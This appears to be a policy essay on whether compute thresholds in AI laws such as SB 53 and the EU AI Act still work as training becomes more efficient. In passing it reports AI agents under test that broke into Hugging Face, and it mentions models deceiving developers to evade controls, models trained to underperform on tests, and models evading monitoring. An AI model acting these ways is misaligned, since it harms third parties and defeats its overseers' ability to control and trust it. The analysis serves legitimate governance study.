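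Revising a threshold also takes time. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill signed in autumn 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless legislators pass it as an urgent measure. If compute needs fall 3-fold to 10-fold a year, a threshold that is right today would be 3 to 12 times too high by then.

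Efficiency policy adds a little to this drift. If a public programme produces a one-off 20% cut in compute needs, the effect is the same as raising the threshold by a quarter. This weakens the rule, but the change is small compared with the tenfold difference between the thresholds that the EU and California chose.

### Too many models above the line and capable ones below it

Regulators also have the opposite problem, because training runs keep growing and a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. France and Germany have called for the EU to raise its threshold, and the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026.

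Strong models are appearing below the legal thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Neither triggers the EU's presumption, though the Commission could still designate such models.

Both problems can get worse at once. Suppose the largest training run grows 3.4-fold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold. The largest known run used 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a year later the largest would use 170 times the threshold. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would then be further behind the leaders, but as capable as a model that had needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier.

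Officials will conclude that the threshold is too low and wastes time if they compare that model with the frontier, but too high if they ask whether it could help somebody make a weapon. Comparison with the frontier is a safer guide for cyberattacks, where stronger models can help the defenders, than for biological weapons.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, the evidence that *frontier* models could be trained with less than 10^26 FLOP came from outside estimates. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported his comments in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

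Informed outsiders had guessed much higher. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum LessWrong, put the largest 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* and thought that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

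*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to the article, McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the pace of the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concluded that progress could speed up even if training runs stop growing, as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, and that a law covering only models above 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable ones. He acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively, since laboratories usually keep these numbers secret, but thought the issue was important enough to justify it.

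McCandlish gave no total for any model, so "most" in the disclosure could leave out the strongest ones. In a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that the models below that threshold include several versions of Opus, Anthropic's next tier down. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has three unreleased ones, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2.

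McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN notes, but he did not explain what else it includes. This matters because laboratories often build a new model by continuing to train an old one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 4 × 10^25 to make its successor. Neither run passes 10^26, but SB 53 requires the developer to count both, which brings the successor to 1.2 × 10^26. Distillation raises a similar question, because McCandlish's figure may leave out the compute used for the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled.

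Despite these gaps, the disclosure confirms that some models at the frontier were below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the law's first year. Anthropic still has duties as a developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, as the word "most" suggests. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models above it, so Anthropic's publications about its other models are voluntary. An equally efficient developer that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer.

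### California's review of its own law

California had already started to reconsider SB 53. Newsom ordered a review in September 2026, and the state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its outside experts included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study.

The main recommendations are in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incidents.

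None of these headline proposals is a new FLOP figure. The most relevant one is the baseline for all developers, because a developer could not escape it by training more efficiently. It would also cover many companies that pose little risk, so the burden would depend on how much it requires. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer takes on several such duties once it passes 10^26 FLOP and has none before that.

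McCandlish argues that the current 10^26 threshold has already caused a failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying only on this threshold left the incident outside the law. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services conceded that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

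Snow may have meant a different threshold. Forkast, a trade news site, blames the definition of a reportable incident, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. By Forkast's account, a compute threshold of 10^25, or none, would have made no difference. This explanation is more convincing because the harm test alone was probably enough to exclude the break-in. Widening incident reporting, as the review proposes, would address this problem, but lowering the compute threshold would not.

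The design questions go beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment led by Scott Singer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, with companies disclosing their practices and the state checking them. On that view, when the law misses a capable model, the lost information matters more than the immediate danger, and a legislature would need that information to choose the next threshold.

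### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. In June 2026 it proposed that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25 for large developers' models, IT之家 reports. In October Politico obtained the company's confidential draft of a federal bill, which would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

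The draft bill drew objections from two sides. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill's conditions for blocking a model would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, as on the defensive.

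David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the compute figure. On 17 October he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure, and that established companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

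McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first half of that argument. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, the proposed figure is less than ten times below them, not a hundred. The proposed cut is also close to what better algorithms would require. If compute needs have fallen 3- to 10-fold a year since Newsom signed SB 53, that would justify cutting the 10^26 figure by a factor of roughly 4 to 15, and Anthropic's proposed factor of 10 falls within that range.

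Sacks's argument is stronger on which companies the threshold will cover later. At the prices in the hypothetical run, 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million in hardware and electricity, which many start-ups can already raise. If hardware keeps improving at 38% a year, the cost will fall to about $4 million in three years. A fixed threshold would then cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

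A revenue test would answer most of this objection. Under SB 53, a company with revenue below $500 million has only the lighter duties, however large its model. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's proposal is also for large developers, which suggests a similar test. The dispute is therefore partly about how the draft defines a large developer and whether that definition would still work as start-ups grow. Firms that offer their models in Europe face a 10^25 FLOP threshold regardless of the draft.

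McCandlish adds that the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models fall between the two figures, though he concedes that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' data. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic chose the figure to burden its rivals, but a rich company can accept a duty that costs a small one much more.

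Neither side has dealt with the models that fall below 10^25. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover more Claude models but, on Epoch AI's estimates, not Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-R1. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, the change would offset one year of that decline.

### Where developers put the savings

The thresholds would hold up best if developers spent everything they saved on larger training runs, and worst if they kept it all. Most developers will do something in between, and a fairly small cut in a run's FLOP count can be enough to take a model below the line. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed r-fold, and the developer puts a fraction ρ of the saving back into its next run. If the last run took C operations, the next takes

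C × [1 ÷ r + ρ × (1 − 1 ÷ r)]

Setting this equal to the threshold gives the smallest fraction that keeps the model above it. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP:

| Last training run | Share of the saving to reinvest after a 3-fold gain | Share after a 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 75% | 81% |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 25% | 44% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | None | 11% |

If the developer in the second row reinvests exactly a quarter of the saving from a 3-fold gain, its next run takes 10^26 FLOP, which is half as many as before and right at the threshold. Its effective compute still rises from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The same company can therefore speed up frontier progress and weaken the thresholds, as long as it reinvests some but not all of the saving.

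Developers can also put the compute they save into experiments, which the legal count leaves out. A laboratory that does this may use more compute than ever while each released model takes less than the legal threshold. This would fit Anthropic's disclosure, though the company has not published how it divides its compute. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute outside the final runs of released models, so the pattern is probably common.

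So reinvestment protects a threshold only if the compute goes into runs that count toward it, for the models that matter. The very largest runs will stay above all the current thresholds for a while, whatever efficiency programmes achieve. The models most likely to fall below them are those one step behind the largest, such as Opus models if Nesov is right, and those that followers build with help from distillation.

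A threshold that triggers reports can still work as compute needs fall, because officials still learn about the largest models and can ask about the rest. A ban is more fragile. The commenter backslashN thought the disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

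Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods give a threefold gain, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is far beyond a small hidden cluster. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Running at half their peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second each, 16 chips would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations.

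Better algorithms would quickly shorten that time. If compute needs fall 3-fold a year, a one-year run on 16 chips would be enough to reach the same capability after about five and a half years. If they fall 10-fold a year, the wait would be about two years and seven months. If the capability had needed 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks assumed for leading models, the waits would be about seven and a half years at the slower rate and three years and seven months at the faster one.

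## Rules that could hold up as training becomes more efficient

As compute needs fall, a fixed FLOP threshold leaves out increasingly capable models every year. Legislators could respond in several ways, each with tradeoffs. They could lower the threshold on a schedule, or base rules on measures that stay relevant as algorithms improve, such as a company's size, a model's test scores or its prediction error. They could also limit the total compute that AI uses, or slow research that reduces the compute needed for training.

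### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A law could cut its own compute threshold by a set factor every year unless the regulator stops the cut. The threshold would then keep up with more efficient training by default, whereas SB 53's threshold weakens unless California's legislature updates it.

Legislators would have to choose the annual factor in advance, and the evidence supports anything from 3 to 20. Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and the law cuts it threefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. After two years, the threshold is 11 times too high to cover models as capable as those it first covered. If the law instead cuts it tenfold a year and the compute needed falls only threefold, the threshold after two years is 11 times too low, at 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1 million at the prices in the hypothetical training run.

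Cutting the threshold too little puts the public at risk, while cutting it too much burdens universities and start-ups. A threefold cut looks like the better default because it is at the low end of the range and would seldom be too large. A regulator with the power to designate individual models could cover some of those that fall below the threshold.

A threshold in effective compute would replace the forecast with a measurement. The regulator would choose a reference recipe, such as a published method from 2024, and use it to train models with different amounts of compute. Suppose these models score 40 on a test with 10^23 FLOP, 50 with 10^24 and 60 with 10^25. If a company's model scores 60 after training with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP, five times its actual compute. On another test, the same model might only match a reference model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.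 A threshold of 5 × 10^24 effective FLOP would then cover the model under the first test but not the second.

The developer bears this uncertainty, because it cannot know whether its model will cross the threshold until somebody tests the finished model. The regulator also has to extrapolate for any model stronger than its largest reference run, and the gains from some algorithms change with scale. Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation for similar reasons. If the regulator has to test the finished model anyway, it could use the test score instead of effective compute.

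### Triggers based on test scores or on the company

Researchers most often use Epoch AI's capabilities index for this purpose. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, the index uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of results, so it can place a new model on the scale even if the model has taken only some of the tests.

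A threshold on this index would not drift as algorithms improve. A threshold of 145 would have covered both GPT-5 (150) and Kimi K2.5 (148), while the EU's compute threshold covers only GPT-5.

However, testing comes late, and an overall score can hide one dangerous skill. A company could also train its model to do badly on the tests. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, recommends that governments use private benchmarks and let auditors test companies' internal models. It suggests that auditors fine-tune a model on the relevant tasks to bring out hidden abilities.

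Rules can also depend on traits of the developer, such as revenue. SB 53's revenue test is easy to check, and a company cannot avoid it by training more efficiently. But it does not cover a new, well-funded lab with few customers.

A trigger based on a company's total compute would include the failed experiments that the legal count for a single model leaves out, but outsiders would need a way to check the total. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

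*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the checks could work. A company would log the chip-hours, user, model and data for each job, then classify each job by whether it makes the company's models more capable. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and descriptions of some randomly chosen non-capability projects, and an independent auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The hardest part is classifying the work, since much safety research also improves capabilities.

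They would then cap the share of compute that goes to capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% would divide a company's capabilities compute by 4.4. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would make up for that in 16 months, even without new chips. However, a company with less compute for experiments would probably find improvements more slowly.

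### Limiting pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on how well a model predicts text, as measured by its loss. Loss is the average of −ln p over text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.69 means 50%.

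Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's abilities come from learning to compress a huge body of text, which is equivalent to predicting it. To support this, he published OpenAI's own loss figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. Pachocki wrote that major capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged at losses below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

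The proposed loss limit addresses the main weakness of compute thresholds because a developer cannot get around it by training more efficiently. Better algorithms and better data both lower the loss, so a developer already at the limit can only use them to reach the same loss with fewer operations, which does not produce a stronger pre-trained model.

Comparing loss per token between companies is harder. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one company used 20% more tokens for the same text, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.76 per token instead of 0.91, and would seem better than models that OpenAI released years later. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this distortion.

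Small errors would still matter because, on the MIT team's curve for transformers, cutting the avoidable part of the loss by a tenth takes about three times as much compute.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

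| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

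A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. A loss limit would also have done little to slow OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss changed little between the two models, while post-training and reasoning drove most of the company's progress.

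The case for a limit is stronger now, because loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. Anthropic's unreleased November model also had a much lower loss than its predecessors, 机器之心 reports. If pre-training is again a large source of progress, a limit would slow some of that progress, although developers could still put the saved compute into reinforcement learning.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think other measures would work better. In their extreme example of cheating, a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity. They also warn of an "overhang", in which companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not use, and anyone who broke the limit or stole the methods could then advance very quickly. Public research on efficient pre-training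 would add to that stock of unused methods.

Kaplan's objections apply mainly to a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about whether loss should carry much weight in a limit. Loss is the hardest of these measures to reduce by choosing easy tests, while capability scores better reflect what reinforcement learning adds. A limit that applied whenever either measure passed its threshold would be harder to avoid than one based on a single measure, though it would also stop some harmless models.

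### Computation spent when a model is used

Neither a FLOP count nor a loss measurement covers what happens after a model's initial training. OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher, because OpenAI had trained it to reason and it could use far more computation for each answer.

An operator can generate many answers and keep the best one, which raises the quality of its answers without adding to the model's training compute. A model with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V3, uses about 7 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer, at two operations per parameter for each token. Generating a thousand answers takes a thousand times as much, which is still less than a ten-millionth of the EU's training threshold.

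Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the main threshold regimes imposes a duty on inference. He suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that a developer might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by taking one trained with 10^24 and letting it reason for longer or sample more answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training add different amounts of capability per operation, and that extra compute probably adds more capability in reasoning training than in pre-training.

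In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued that new laws relied on scaling up pre-training just as that approach might be reaching its limits. Pre-training has since improved again, so his more lasting point is that laws need to cover gains from reasoning at the time of use.

Regulators could ask cloud companies and model providers to identify customers, keep records and refuse dangerous requests. Ansari rates 20 such measures and finds that 15 can use technology already in commercial use. But none works well against a capable state that runs its own models. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although controls outside the model may still work. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does.

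*The Closing Window* notes that a few chips are enough to run a frontier model. Very heavy use still needs many, so if a dangerous skill appeared only when a model reasoned for an extremely long time, operators might need large clusters that governments could already monitor.

### Caps and taxes

Economists usually recommend pairing efficiency with a cap or a tax, so that lower costs do not increase total resource use. In the earlier example, halving the compute needed per unit of service doubled total compute from 100 to 200 when the elasticity of demand was 2. With a cap of 100, total compute cannot rise, and customers get twice as much service instead of four times as much. If the government then lowers the cap to 50, customers still get as much service as they did before the efficiency gain, with half the compute, which makes the lower cap easier to accept.

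A tax can do the same by keeping the price of the service from falling. If a better method cuts the compute needed by a fraction η, the tax has to add η ÷ (1 − η) to the price of compute, which is 100% when compute needs halve. If compute needs fall threefold a year, the tax has to reach 200% after one year, 800% after two and 2,600% after three. No government is likely to do this, and a smaller tax would cancel only part of the rebound. A cap or tax in one region would also push computing elsewhere. Europe already hosts little frontier training, so a European limit would do even less to slow frontier AI development.

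Unfortunately, a cap on the FLOP in a single training run also encourages the progress in algorithms and data that undermines it. Suppose a developer would choose a run of 10^27 FLOP, but the law allows only 10^26. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same value, an extra operation at the cap is worth ten times what it costs, but the developer cannot buy it. Better algorithms and data become the only ways to improve pre-training. At the prices in the hypothetical run, the developer also saves about $960 million on compute, which it can spend on finding them.

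Governments could also tax the use of models. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens that a model processes for its final customers. They want to replace tax revenue that governments may lose as AI takes over paid work, not to save energy or slow AI. The company that rents out the chips would check the token count. If it could not, it would use a standard rate, and as a last resort it would ask for access to the model. Companies that run open models on their own hardware would be hard to tax.

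Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a FLOP tax partly because efficiency gains would not reduce it. If a provider finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a FLOP tax falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. But this holds only for a fixed charge per token. Their own example is a 10% surcharge on the price, so the tax would also fall if the provider passed on its saving to customers.

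A FLOP tax falls as providers use less computation, which is an advantage for an energy policy because it rewards them for doing so. A token tax gives providers no extra reason to reduce computation, but it discourages additional use. If the price elasticity of demand is about 1, a 10% tax would cut use by about 10%. The price of reaching a given test score has been falling 5- to 10-fold a year, so about two to three weeks of ordinary progress would offset that cut.

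### Restricting research that makes training cheaper

If a cap on compute makes developers look harder for better algorithms, it matters how much compute the search takes. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the floating-point operations (FLOP) in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, now very old. A quarter of the improvements took almost no FLOP, because they compute the same result faster and can be tested without a full training run.

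About half of the algorithmic improvements would have been possible even if nobody could have used more than eight H100 chips, or more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

The study probably understates the compute that innovation takes, because it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the secret work of closed companies. The compute behind new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same cap would block more of them by 2028. On the other hand, the study counts every improvement equally. The transformer, which accounts for most of the progress in the MIT estimate, was among the improvements that took the least compute and would have passed under either cap. Barnett adds that a scarcity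 of compute might steer researchers towards methods that need little of it and suit small models, which would be the worst outcome for a compute threshold.

*The Closing Window* concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check each other's compliance, but leaves open which research they would ban. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and the larger tests are easier to detect. He also estimates that only thousands to tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier.

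Scher lists 28 measures. Several have precedents, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and inspectors stationed inside companies. The United States, for example, has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could scan companies' code for banned methods and report only violations. Other measures include reviewing papers before publication and giving researchers lie-detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the work will be harder for inspectors to detect because anyone can copy such a system. However, monitoring those systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

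These restrictions would greatly hinder science. Scher roughly guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its former level. The ban could also cover work like FlashAttention, which a small academic team published, and much of the research that Green AI called for. That harm would be hard to justify in support of the AI Act or SB 53, which mostly require tests and reports. The restrictions make more sense as part of an international halt, where a single hidden method could defeat the whole agreement.

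A milder rule would limit which AI systems can do AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. This would slow algorithmic progress most when AI systems were contributing the most to it, and human researchers could still work and publish freely. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research.

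### Choosing which efficiency to promote

Governments can reduce the conflict without these restrictions by choosing what their efficiency policies reward. Facility efficiency is the safest to reward, because it does not change the FLOP count and saves frontier developers little money. A government worried about speed should set standards for yearly rather than peak PUE, because a peak standard would let power-limited sites run more chips.

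Disclosure also carries little risk, because a developer can report the energy and FLOP used to train a model without revealing its training methods. Regulators could use the figures to see how fast compute needs are falling, particularly for models just below a threshold.

An energy label for models would need more care, because a label based on energy per answer would encourage companies to compress and distil their models, which spreads capability. Grading models within narrow tasks, such as translation or sorting documents, would reward small specialised models without favouring compressed or distilled copies of general ones.

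Public funding for training methods is the hardest case. Funding agencies could ask researchers to test each method in training runs of several sizes, since a method whose savings grow with the size of the run will help the largest developers most. The agencies could publish most results freely and consult regulators before releasing the few that would make a large difference at the frontier. Small experiments would sometimes give them the wrong idea of how much a method saves in large runs.

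The European Commission could add a condition to any standard on energy-efficient development under Article 40. A developer that used a compute-saving method and ended up below 10^25 FLOP would still send the AI Office its model's FLOP count and benchmark scores. The Commission would then have the information it needed to decide whether to designate the model.
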